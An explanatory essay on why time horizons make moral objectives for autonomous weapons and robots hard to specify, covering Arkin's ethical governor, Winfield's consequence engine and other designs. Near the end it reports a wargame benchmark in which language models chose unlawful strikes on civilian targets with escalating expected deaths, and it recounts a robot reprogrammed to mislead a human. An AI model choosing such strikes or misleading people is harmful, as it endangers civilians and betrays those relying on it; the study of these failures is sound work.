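# Giving autonomous weapons and robots moral objectives when the consequences outlast observation

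## What is a moral objective for a machine, and why does time make it hard to specify?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some engineers want to give such weapons, and other robots, a moral objective, which is an outcome, such as the fewest deaths, that the machine should bring about or avoid for moral reasons. Time makes this objective hard to specify because the machine has only seconds to choose an action and its sensors detect only the first effects, while a strike or a rescue can cause or prevent deaths for years. A machine can therefore do well on everything that anyone measures and still cause more deaths than if it had not been used.

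### How far autonomy has gone

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, however crude its mechanism. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take the United States Department of Defense's definition as standard. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick out and attack targets after activation with no more input from an operator. This definition does not require artificial intelligence. As they point out, it covers landmines, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar emissions) and missile-defence systems, all of which armies have fielded for decades.

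The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies weapons by the human's place in the "loop" that ends in firing. A pistol keeps the human in the loop because it fires only when someone pulls the trigger. When the human is on the loop, the machine does part of the work and a person can always intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the machine both selects and engages targets. The entry puts a sentry gun in this last category, even though a commander can switch it off, because the gun picks its own targets while it is running. The US Navy's Phalanx system and Israel's Iron Dome also belong there because a person watching them cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine.

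Autonomous systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome routinely shoot at incoming missiles and similar threats. It is harder to establish whether armies now let machines find and attack people on their own. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, countries already develop and use weapons that can select targets and use force against them unaided. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports of testing, integration and deployment. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far a human took part in a particular attack. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that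 drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers two years earlier, a claim that remains unproven. Autonomous attacks on people may well have happened, but outsiders have no way to count them.

Civilian robots raise the same questions, partly because they share the technology. *Warfare* notes that a driverless car relies on computer vision much like a weapon's. The car has to recognise a pedestrian and then decide how to respond.

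In early September 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on its own description of autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Lundgren and Wood report that the description largely follows the American one, but adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. In a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair states for the record that the test is what a system is capable of doing, and that the group declined to base it on what the system was designed for. Lundgren and Wood think this makes the description too broad, since an interceptor built to hit missiles can also kill people when debris falls on an inhabited area. The example also matters here because those deaths happen after the interception has succeeded,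 and in a different place.

States still disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia had opposed new prohibitions. In the transcript of a September meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said the weapons have advantages that could significantly reduce the negative impact of their use. That claim means little because he did not say over what period to measure the impact.

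### Objectives, constraints and the law

An objective ranks outcomes. For example, an objective of minimizing deaths ranks a plan higher if fewer people die. A constraint forbids certain actions, such as firing on an ambulance, whatever they would achieve. The two conflict if firing on an ambulance would save ten people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", software that withholds permission to fire when a rule forbids the shot, relies mainly on constraints.

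Philosophers also distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how an agent should choose. A triage nurse sorts casualties by pulse and breathing because they are quick guides to who will live, not because treating the patient with the fastest pulse is right in itself. Similarly, someone can believe that the right act is the one that leads to the fewest deaths and still not want the machine to calculate deaths, because the calculation is slow and error-prone. "The weapon should minimise deaths" could therefore mean either that people should judge the weapon by how many deaths result or that the weapon should calculate them.

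The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and two of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at military targets. Timing already complicates this constraint. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC therefore asks states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which are much less likely to change status between activation and impact.

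Proportionality is harder. The rule stands in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The Article forbids an attack, as indiscriminate, if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property "expected" from it, taken separately or together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". (Not every state has joined the Protocol. Türkiye reminded the expert group that it has not, according to the United Nations transcript.)

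The rule has the form of a constraint, but applying it requires forecasting. "Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to what the attacker can foresee beforehand, so an attack does not become unlawful merely because it turns out badly. The commander weighs each attack separately. This holds even on the reading that the United Kingdom and some other states declared on joining, which takes the anticipated advantage to be that of the attack as a whole rather than of its separate parts. The Article also sets no limit on how long after an attack civilian harm still counts. The expert group's July 2026 draft had the same gap. As the ICRC summarises it, the text would prohibit using these weapons where their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, but it does not specify which effects count or how long after the attack they can occur.

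### What the First Law of Robotics demands

The best-known moral rule for machines is the First Law of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). It forbids a robot to injure people, or to let them come to harm "through inaction". Obeying orders comes second and self-preservation third.

The plot of Asimov's "Runaround" depends on a forecast. As Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* retells it, the robot Speedy is sent to collect selenium and meets a dangerous gas. It retreats to save itself, returns to follow its order once the threat recedes, and ends up going in circles. Its human custodians break the loop by putting themselves in danger and telling Speedy that they will die unless it brings the selenium. Speedy has not seen anyone come to harm, so it is acting on a statement about what will happen if it does nothing.

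In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn that law into working code. They begin with a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole. It fills the hole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The robot has carried out its order and endangered anyone who drives past afterward.

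Their tool was a planner, a program that starts from a description of the world, $W_0$, and searches for a sequence of actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ that reaches a goal. Each action turns one description into the next, so $W_j$ is the world after action $j$. One way to bring harm into such a program is a utility function, which ranks states of the world from better to worse. That is an objective in the sense above, and Weld and Etzioni avoided it because of its cost: the program must look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan there is. They used a constraint instead, which they named dont-disturb. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every step $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every particular thing to which the condition $C$ could apply,

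$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in } W_j.$$

Suppose $C$ is "this file either has a copy on tape or still exists", and a user asks the program to free up disk space. Before adding a delete command to its plan, the program checks each of the command's listed effects against $C$. Deleting a file that has no copy on tape would make $C$ false, so the program either archives the file first or does not delete it. This check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

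The test ignores anything that happens after the plan ends at step $n$. Weld and Etzioni also explicitly assume that the machine has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing except the machine changes the world, and that every action has fixed, fully predictable effects, all listed in its description. The machine therefore predicts effects only by reading them off a list that a programmer wrote. If the entry for "drop bomb" omits "water supply fails", the plan passes the test. If the entry includes the failure but the people who drink from the river fall ill after step $n$, the plan still satisfies a constraint against killing them. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation, and they closed by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

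They made much less headway with the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. They suggested extending the constraints to other agents, so that the machine would try to prevent violations by anyone. But any attempt to formalise the inaction clause without complete information is, in their words, "fraught with difficulties". Such a machine might turn down useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it might be able to prevent. The first half of the law requires a machine to predict the effects of its own acts, whereas the inaction clause requires it to predict what will happen to everybody else if it does nothing, and which of those events it could change. *Beyond Asimov* attributes the trouble with applying the laws to today's robots partly to these same limits, since physical machines have limited resources and work in uncertain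 situations that keep changing.

### A convoy and a water pump

A hypothetical case shows why time makes a moral objective hard to specify. An autonomous aircraft detects an enemy convoy. If the convoy gets through, 3 people will die that day. The aircraft strikes and stops the convoy, killing 1 person. The blast also breaks a water pump, and twelve months later 4 people die of disease from dirty water.

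Let $D_{\text{wait}}(H)$ be the number of deaths up to time $H$ if the aircraft holds its fire, and $D_{\text{strike}}(H)$ the number if it attacks. The balance of lives is

$$B(H) = D_{\text{wait}}(H) - D_{\text{strike}}(H).$$

After one day, $B = 3 - 1 = 2$, a net gain of two lives. After thirteen months, $B = 3 - 5 = -2$, a net loss of two lives. The first count was accurate, the sensors worked, and the weapon hit its target, but by the criterion "fewest deaths" the strike was still the worse act.

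The observation window is the period after an action in which someone records its effects and can use them to correct the machine or its designers. The horizon, which may be longer or shorter, is how far into the future the machine's calculation counts consequences. If the horizon is two years but the window is one day, the machine predicts deaths from disease and nobody checks the predictions. If the window is two years but the horizon is one day, the designers learn about the pump, but the machine keeps ignoring pumps until the designers rewrite it. If both last a day, every strike of this kind is recorded as a success, and a machine that learns from those records will learn to carry out more of them.

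The aircraft in the example follows a local decision rule, a rule that settles one choice at a time from what the machine can observe or predict at that moment. Its rule might be: fire if the predicted deaths from firing are fewer than the predicted deaths from waiting. Since no prediction is certain, the rule needs expected values. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the strike breaks the pump and 4 people die as a result, and treat the other figures as certain. Striking then costs $1 + 4p$ expected deaths, and waiting costs 3. Striking comes out better when

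$$1 + 4p < 3, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 0.3$, the strike leads to 2.2 expected deaths, compared with 3 without it. Firing on those odds is reasonable even if the pump then breaks, so a bad result does not by itself prove that the rule is bad. But a one-day horizon does make the rule bad, because it removes the term $4p$ and the machine then fires whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

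A longer horizon restores the term, but then someone has to estimate $p$. That requires records of what happened to other pumps and the people who drank from them, which a one-day window never produces. A designer could also use a discount factor to give later deaths less weight. Some philosophers argue that no value of $p$ is defensible when effects are remote enough, a condition they call cluelessness.

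The legal test would not settle the case either, because it weighs the civilian death and the damage to the pump against the military advantage of stopping the convoy, rather than comparing lives lost with lives saved. The 3 people the strike saved count only to the extent that saving them is part of that advantage. The 4 later deaths count if an attacker could have expected them, but how far the duty to anticipate such deaths extends is contested.

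A human pilot could make the same mistake with the same convoy, but a commander who plans that strike knows the target and can check a map for what is beside the road. Anews points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Unless that person can change the horizon, the weapon uses the one its designers chose before anyone knew about the pump.

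## How have harm-minimising rules been built into weapons and robots?

Since about 2009, engineers have tried several ways to build rules that limit harm into weapons and robots. Some programs block forbidden attacks and then search for the least damaging way to carry out a permitted one. A simpler proposal only blocks forbidden attacks. Other programs simulate each action a robot could take next and choose the one that leaves people safest. All of them have a horizon, a limit on how far ahead they consider consequences, even if their designers never specified it. In the robots described here, it is never more than a minute or two.

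### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated the ethical governor in simulation, with funding from the US Army Research Office. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a bolt-on component between the robot's control program and the hardware that fires the weapon. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor allows, changes or blocks it. Arkin hypothesised that machines built this way could eventually behave more humanely in battle than human soldiers do.

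The governor works through its checks in a fixed order, and only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The robot must first have identified the target with enough certainty, measured against a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look. The governor then turns sensor readings and map data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It tests these against a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. Last come the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. If $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are the prohibitions and $O_1, \dots, O_k$ the obligations, the attack goes forward only when

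$$\text{no } F_i \text{ applies, and at least one } O_j \text{ does.}$$

The default is therefore to hold fire. An attack that breaks no rule still fails the test unless some order requires it.

Up to this point the governor is a set of constraints. Proportionality is different, because here the program ranks outcomes. A subroutine, the collateral damage estimator, looks for the weapon and release position (the point from which the aircraft drops or launches the weapon) that cause the least "carnage":

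1. Start with the weapon most effective against this target.
2. Take every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target, and check the prohibitions again for each, since a bomb aimed lawfully at a convoy can still damage a hospital.
3. For each position that passes, estimate the carnage, which combines damage to structures with the number of civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly soldiers hit. Keep the position with the lowest figure.
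4. If that figure is acceptable for a target of this importance, fire. If not, move to a less effective weapon and repeat. If no weapon passes, hold fire.

A lookup table defines "acceptable" collateral damage by setting a maximum for each level of the target's military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
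| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's group chose these values only for illustration, and an army would have to supply its own. Grades 3 and 4 have the same ceiling. Grade 5 has none, so only the prohibitions can stop the attack. Someone also has to decide how many deaths count as "low" and give the program that answer as an input. This is arguably the hardest moral question in the design.

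The search stops at the first weapon whose best release position keeps carnage under the ceiling. It never compares that weapon with less effective ones, so it can miss one that would kill fewer people.

The group ran the prototype on simulated missions and described two in detail. In both, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route with permission to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The targets have a necessity of 2, so the table allows only low collateral damage. For the demonstration, the control program proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so all the restraint comes from the governor.

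On the first mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and the aircraft has identified them with confidence. But the governor's list prohibits attacks on cultural property, and the prototype treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark. Since one applicable prohibition is enough to rule out an attack, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the system's mission planner, without the search over weapons ever starting.

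In the second mission, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an obligation does ("enemy convoys must be engaged"), so the program searches for a release position. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the apartment building, which would exceed the permitted damage. It chooses a release position for a GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

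In the prototype's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. The missile would have put far less ground at risk, but the search started with the bomb and stopped when it found a position under the ceiling. Whether that was the right trade depends on how much it matters to stop the convoy, which the governor represents only by the number 2.

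This calculation counts only the harm done when the weapon explodes. Each weapon has one radius for damage to structures, one for combatants and one for civilians, and the program estimates what lies inside them. The designers mentioned indirect civilian casualties as a reason to refuse a shot, but the weapon data contain nothing from which to compute deaths outside the blast. In the case of the convoy beside the water pump, the governor would add the pump to the carnage as a damaged structure if it stood within the structural radius, but would not count the four people who die of disease a year later. It would also approve a bomb that cut a hospital's power line a mile from the building, as though the hospital were unharmed.

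The governor also does not keep a running total of deaths. It recomputes its evidence on every cycle, and its search takes only three inputs: the target, the target's military necessity and the setting. It therefore does not consider earlier attacks. If the aircraft met ten convoys, each with a taxi parked beside it, the governor could approve all ten attacks as "low" collateral damage, and no other part of the program would add up the deaths.

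Arkin's laboratory also built a companion component that uses the results of one attack to adjust the robot's behaviour in later ones. *Moral Emotions for Robots* describes this "ethical adaptor", which uses a mathematical model of guilt taken from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. When an attack causes unexpectedly high battle damage, the adaptor changes the robot's behaviour to make a recurrence less likely. The group demonstrated it in simulation. Because the adaptor responds to unexpected damage rather than total damage, ten attacks that each killed exactly as many people as predicted would not trigger it. It also depends on someone reporting the damage, and nobody reports a death from cholera a year later as battle damage.

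In the first published version of the governor, the main loop went straight from the search to "engage target", although the search subroutine could report failure. Arkin and colleagues added the missing instruction, which is to not engage and to continue the mission if the search fails. They also concede that the design assumes accurate identification of targets, which they call "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected faster processors, better sensors and networked data to close the gap eventually.

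### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought the governor was designed to do too much. They call it the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" machine, one that reasons about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. Such a machine must interpret many inputs and settle conflicts between interests, and each interpretation could introduce a fatal error. They propose "minimally-just" AI instead, which deals only with what is clearly impermissible.

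In their design, people choose every target through the normal military process and send its details to the weapon, which does not weigh deaths against military gain. On the way, its sensors check the target area for a short list of protected things: symbols such as the red cross, sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, and signs of surrender, including electronic beacons. If one appears unexpectedly, the weapon overrides its order and switches to a failsafe. Otherwise it continues the attack.

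Because of the word "unexpectedly", a clinic near the target does not stop the weapon if the planners already knew about it and approved the strike anyway. Galliott and Scholz added this condition because enemies might paint red crosses on ammunition stores, which the law forbids as perfidy. Planners could check a suspicious symbol with the Red Cross before the attack and tell the weapon to expect it. But the condition also means that the weapon offers no protection against a bad decision the planners made knowingly.

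A second worry is that someone could fool the image recognition. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues had shown that markings resembling ordinary wear could make a program read every stop sign in a test as a 45 mph speed limit. This suggests that someone could also hide a red cross from a weapon. Galliott and Scholz reply that Jiajun Lu and colleagues repeated the test with a program that first locates the sign and then classifies it, as a weapon would have to do. That program, they say, recognised the stop signs every time. This is one experiment on road signs, and Galliott and Scholz say the question needs more research. They want governments to share the code and training images openly so that others can keep attacking and repairing them. The article reports no test of a minimally-just weapon.

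The two designs differ most in what they have to predict. For every release position it considers, the governor must forecast how many people the weapon will hit and which structures it will damage. The minimally-just weapon must recognise what is in front of it and assume that the scene will not change before impact. Recognition is easier, but this design does not consider how many people are at risk. The taxi in Arkin's second scenario carries no protected symbol and is not surrendering, so nothing on Galliott and Scholz's list would have saved its occupants.

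The weapon's effective horizon is its remaining flight time. A list of protected sites can still protect people long after that if the programmer who writes it thinks ahead. Adding the water pump to the list would spare the four people who drink from it, without requiring the weapon to forecast any disease. The programmer would have to make that forecast instead, and could do so only for pumps they knew about.

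Galliott and Scholz regard minimally-just AI as morally required and the maximal kind as optional, since a veto can do little harm of its own. That reasoning is not quite right if the goal is to minimise deaths, because refusing to fire can also lead to deaths. In the convoy case, three people die when the aircraft holds its fire. A weapon that aborts because a red cross has appeared lets the convoy through, and its rule does not account for those three deaths or any other consequence of refusing. The law may well require the refusal anyway.

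### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took the opposite approach and had a robot simulate the consequences of its actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts from an imaginary scene in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each of the robot's four possible next moves, a program called the consequence engine simulates what would happen to the robot and the person, and gives each of them a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

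| Robot's next move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest danger for the person. Here the robot turns right and bumps into the person, because a danger score of 4 is lower than a score of 10.

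This is an objective in the sense of the previous section, since a constraint against injuring people would have ruled out the collision. It also covers the part of Asimov's First Law that Weld and Etzioni found hard to formalise, the duty not to allow harm through inaction. The robot simulates standing still along with its other possible actions and gives it a bad score. The method works in this scene because there is only one hazard and the robot knows where it is. A robot in a city would need to simulate everything that might hurt anyone.

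The group used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, for the experiment. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square with 60 cm sides in an arena of 220 by 180 cm, and robot H could not sense it. An overhead camera system tracked the robots' positions, and the simulations ran on a laptop linked to robot A by radio.

Every half second, the engine took the current positions and headings, simulated robot A driving to each of about 30 points on a grid, scored the results and updated the choice. Computing power set the horizon. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing bought 300 seconds of simulated time:

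$$0.5 \text{ s} \times 600 = 300 \text{ s} = 30 \text{ actions} \times 10 \text{ s each}.$$

The simulator looked ten seconds ahead, long enough for robot H to travel 70 cm. Looking a minute ahead would have left time to simulate only five actions. At the same speed, simulating one action's effects over a year would take more than 14 hours. The simulator also modelled wheels and obstacles, but not harms such as waterborne disease.

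When robot A had only robot H to protect, the system worked every time. A set off toward its own destination, but when the engine predicted that H would reach the hole, A drove into H's path. H's ordinary collision avoidance then steered it away, and A resumed its journey.

### Two people in danger

The group then added a second stand-in for a person, H2, and sent both toward the hole from equal distances. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that robot A rescued one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

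In the 14 failures, there was clearly time to rescue one of the two robots. According to Winfield, the videos show that the rescuing robot "sometimes dithers". It started toward one robot, almost immediately detected that the other was also in danger, and turned toward that one. It lost so much time turning back and forth that both fell in.

A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose robot A is midway between the two, needs 4 seconds to reach either of them, and has 5 seconds before both fall. If it heads straight for one, it saves that one with a second to spare. Now suppose it drives toward H for half a second, turns, and drives back for half a second. It is in the middle again with 4 seconds left, just enough to reach one of them. If it does this once more, 3 seconds remain and it can no longer reach either. Each turn looked as good as the alternative at the time, since the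 two were in equal danger. The program didn't detect that the turns together would use up the time, because it never evaluated a sequence of its own future decisions.

So a local decision rule can defeat its own purpose within seconds, even when all its effects are visible. The experiment's result did not depend on delayed harm.

The cause was that the engine kept no memory of its last decision and began afresh every half second. Winfield and colleagues point out that this is also a strength, because it corrects errors in the simulation, which assumes that robot H moves in a perfectly straight line when the real one wobbles. Each new reading makes the prediction more accurate as A approaches. But A also has no record of having set out to rescue H, so nothing in the engine makes it complete the rescue. The researchers attribute the successes largely to noise. The robots never started at precisely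 the same place or time, so sometimes one of them showed up as endangered first, and A got far enough toward it that the choice no longer changed.

The group could easily have written a tie-breaking rule but deliberately left it out, partly to see how the robot handled a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should choose the rule. One reader of Winfield's post replied with a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which later robots choose at random between equal harms and then stick to the choice. Sticking to it matters because a robot that chose again at random every half second would dither just as badly as one with no tie-breaking rule.

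The 33 runs with toy robots show that a machine can follow a sensible rule correctly at every step and still save fewer people than a cruder machine that always headed for the nearest person and ignored everyone else until it got there. The runs do not give a failure rate for anything outside that arena, because the group set up the tie deliberately and real emergencies are rarely so symmetrical.

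### What followed the consequence engine

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, extended Winfield's work on robots that simulate consequences to walking humanoid NAO robots. They agreed with Arkin that the ethical check belongs in a separate layer that examines proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out, because engineers can then inspect and verify that layer by itself. Their layer used simulations, whereas Arkin's used logical rules. They knew of only two earlier cases of physical robots with even limited moral principles, one of which was the 2014 experiment.

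Their "Ethical Layer" gives harm an exact definition. One of two places in the arena is dangerous. For each option, the robot predicts where the person will end up, at a distance of $d$ metres from the dangerous place, and computes the person's safety as

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}.$$

$S$ is about 0.08 when the person is at the dangerous place, 0.5 when they are 25 cm away and 0.92 at 50 cm. If an option leaves the person within about 36 cm of the danger, $S$ is 0.75 or less and the option's score is $S$ alone. Above 0.75 the person counts as safe, and the score depends on whether the robot obeys its orders and how close the robot itself comes to the danger. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

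With this one formula, the robot behaved as Asimov's three laws require in four experiments. It avoided the dangerous place when it had no orders to go there, and went there when a second NAO robot, standing in for a human, told it to. It blocked the second robot's path to the danger, even though this brought it closer to the danger itself, and it delayed an order to go elsewhere until it had made the rescue. In all four experiments, harm depended on where the second robot would be standing at the end of its predicted walk, so anything that happened after it arrived had no effect on the score. The second robot moved at about 3 cm per second in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, so the prediction reached a minute or two ahead at most.

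The layer also imposed an option only when its score beat the next best by at least 0.2, so that small fluctuations in the readings could not send the robot back and forth. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test this with two people in danger, and it might not help. If rescuing either person scored exactly the same, neither option would lead by 0.2, and under the rule as written the layer would impose neither. The robot would not switch back and forth, but it would carry on with whatever it was doing before and might rescue neither person.

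*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), by the same two researchers, shows that one line of code can determine whether such a robot helps, ignores or misleads a human. In the experiment, a robot helps a stand-in for a human choose between two buttons, one of which brings a reward. The robot knows which button is correct, predicts which one the human is approaching, and points to the correct one if the human is going wrong. It predicts the result of each action for the human, $q_h$, and for itself, $q_e$, and picks the action with the highest $q_h$. When the researchers changed that line of code to use $q_e$, the robot went for the reward itself and ignored the human. When they changed it to $-q_h$, the robot pointed the human to the wrong button.

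Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that the field needs legislation. Their experiment is also relevant to honest designers, because almost all of the program is devoted to prediction, while the moral objective is a single line that can be changed without affecting how well the rest works. If that line leaves out deaths after the first minute, those deaths will not affect the robot's choices, however accurately it predicts them.

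In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield makes a practical case for building on consequences. He argues that a robot can estimate them by simulation, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts on duties or virtues. Galliott and Scholz would say nearly the reverse, that a few fixed prohibitions are the one thing engineers can build safely today. Both are right about their own examples, because a prohibition is easy to build when a camera can see the forbidden thing, and a consequence is easy to estimate when it is a collision within ten seconds. Neither approach handles deaths from a broken water system as easily, because they happen later and out of the camera's view.

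### Language models choosing targets

In all the designs described so far, someone can open the program and read what it counts as harm. This is not possible with systems built on large language models, which take their goals and instructions in ordinary words. The US military has begun to use such models in its planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a project that Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began in March 2025 to draft operational plans and test courses of action in simulated war games. Thunderforge is not an autonomous weapon, because it keeps a human in the loop, but it does propose uses of force. Nobody can look in its code to find how far ahead it considers consequences, and researchers have to infer what harm a model treats as acceptable from the choices it makes.

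Drinkall's benchmark uses a simulated air war. Six fictional countries, all run by the same language model, respond to a crisis over 14 turns. On each turn, every country picks three actions from 30 options, ranging from private messages to air strikes, and another model summarises the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and split the 90 equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

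Fifteen of the 30 actions are strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five hit "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station. Each strike on a civilian or dual-use target has a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, modelled on a figure that US commanders use when they approve strikes. Drinkall set each number by averaging the death tolls of three comparable attacks from the past ten years. The number is 5 for a bridge, 10 for a power station, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential city.

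| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About a sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

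In each simulation, six countries took three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices, so strikes on purely civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. The rule of distinction still forbids these strikes, and all three models chose some. LLaMA-3.1 was more likely than either of the others to choose at least one. The differences in dual-use strikes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the region made little difference overall.

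For all three models, expected deaths per strike rose during the simulation, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall does not explain the rise. This may happen because each country responds to a summary of recent violence, so a somewhat harsher strike looks like a proportionate answer to the one before it. A test that asks a model a single question would miss this. Drinkall makes a similar point about an earlier study by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. A model could refuse every openly illegal order and still drift toward more harmful targets when it chooses them itself.

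The results have serious limitations, most of which Drinkall states himself. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The study had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether officers would have done better. He varied only the region in the instructions, so the results do not show how well a model would obey a plain order to keep civilian deaths low. Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones, and a version trained for military use might behave differently from any of them.

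The scoring is the simulations' main weakness in accounting for delayed harm. The death tolls come from individual attacks, and each strike's score stays fixed whatever happens on later turns. Destroying a power station, for example, counts as 10 deaths even if the hospitals it supplied have no power for the rest of the war. This matters most for dual-use targets, which the models struck between 14 and 18 times per simulation on average, far more often than purely civilian ones.

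## What counts as harm, and compared with what?

Most of the designs described so far score harm with a measure that a programmer chose, such as the number of people inside a blast radius or the distance from a hole. "Minimise harm" and "preserve life" could both describe such a score, but the two instructions can require opposite actions.

In the convoy case without the water pump, 1 person dies if the aircraft strikes and 3 die if it holds its fire. If "harm" means deaths that the aircraft causes, holding fire causes none, so an aircraft that minimises harm never fires. An aircraft that preserves life compares 1 death with 3 and fires.

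The objective of saving the most lives can also lead to conclusions that few people would accept. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use the case of Billy, a healthy man who walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ. Killing Billy for his organs would save four lives on balance, so a hospital with this objective would kidnap him. A weapon with the same objective would kill a bystander whenever doing so saved at least two other people.

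### What the designer has to choose

A count of deaths means little without an end date, because everyone alive today will be dead in 130 years whatever the aircraft does. At that horizon, the balance of lives $B(H)$ for those people is zero, so "fewest deaths" has to mean "fewest deaths before $H$". Counting life-years (the years people go on to live) removes this problem but can reverse the answer. Suppose the strike kills a child with 70 years ahead of her and saves three older people with 20 years each. It saves two lives on balance but loses ten life-years.

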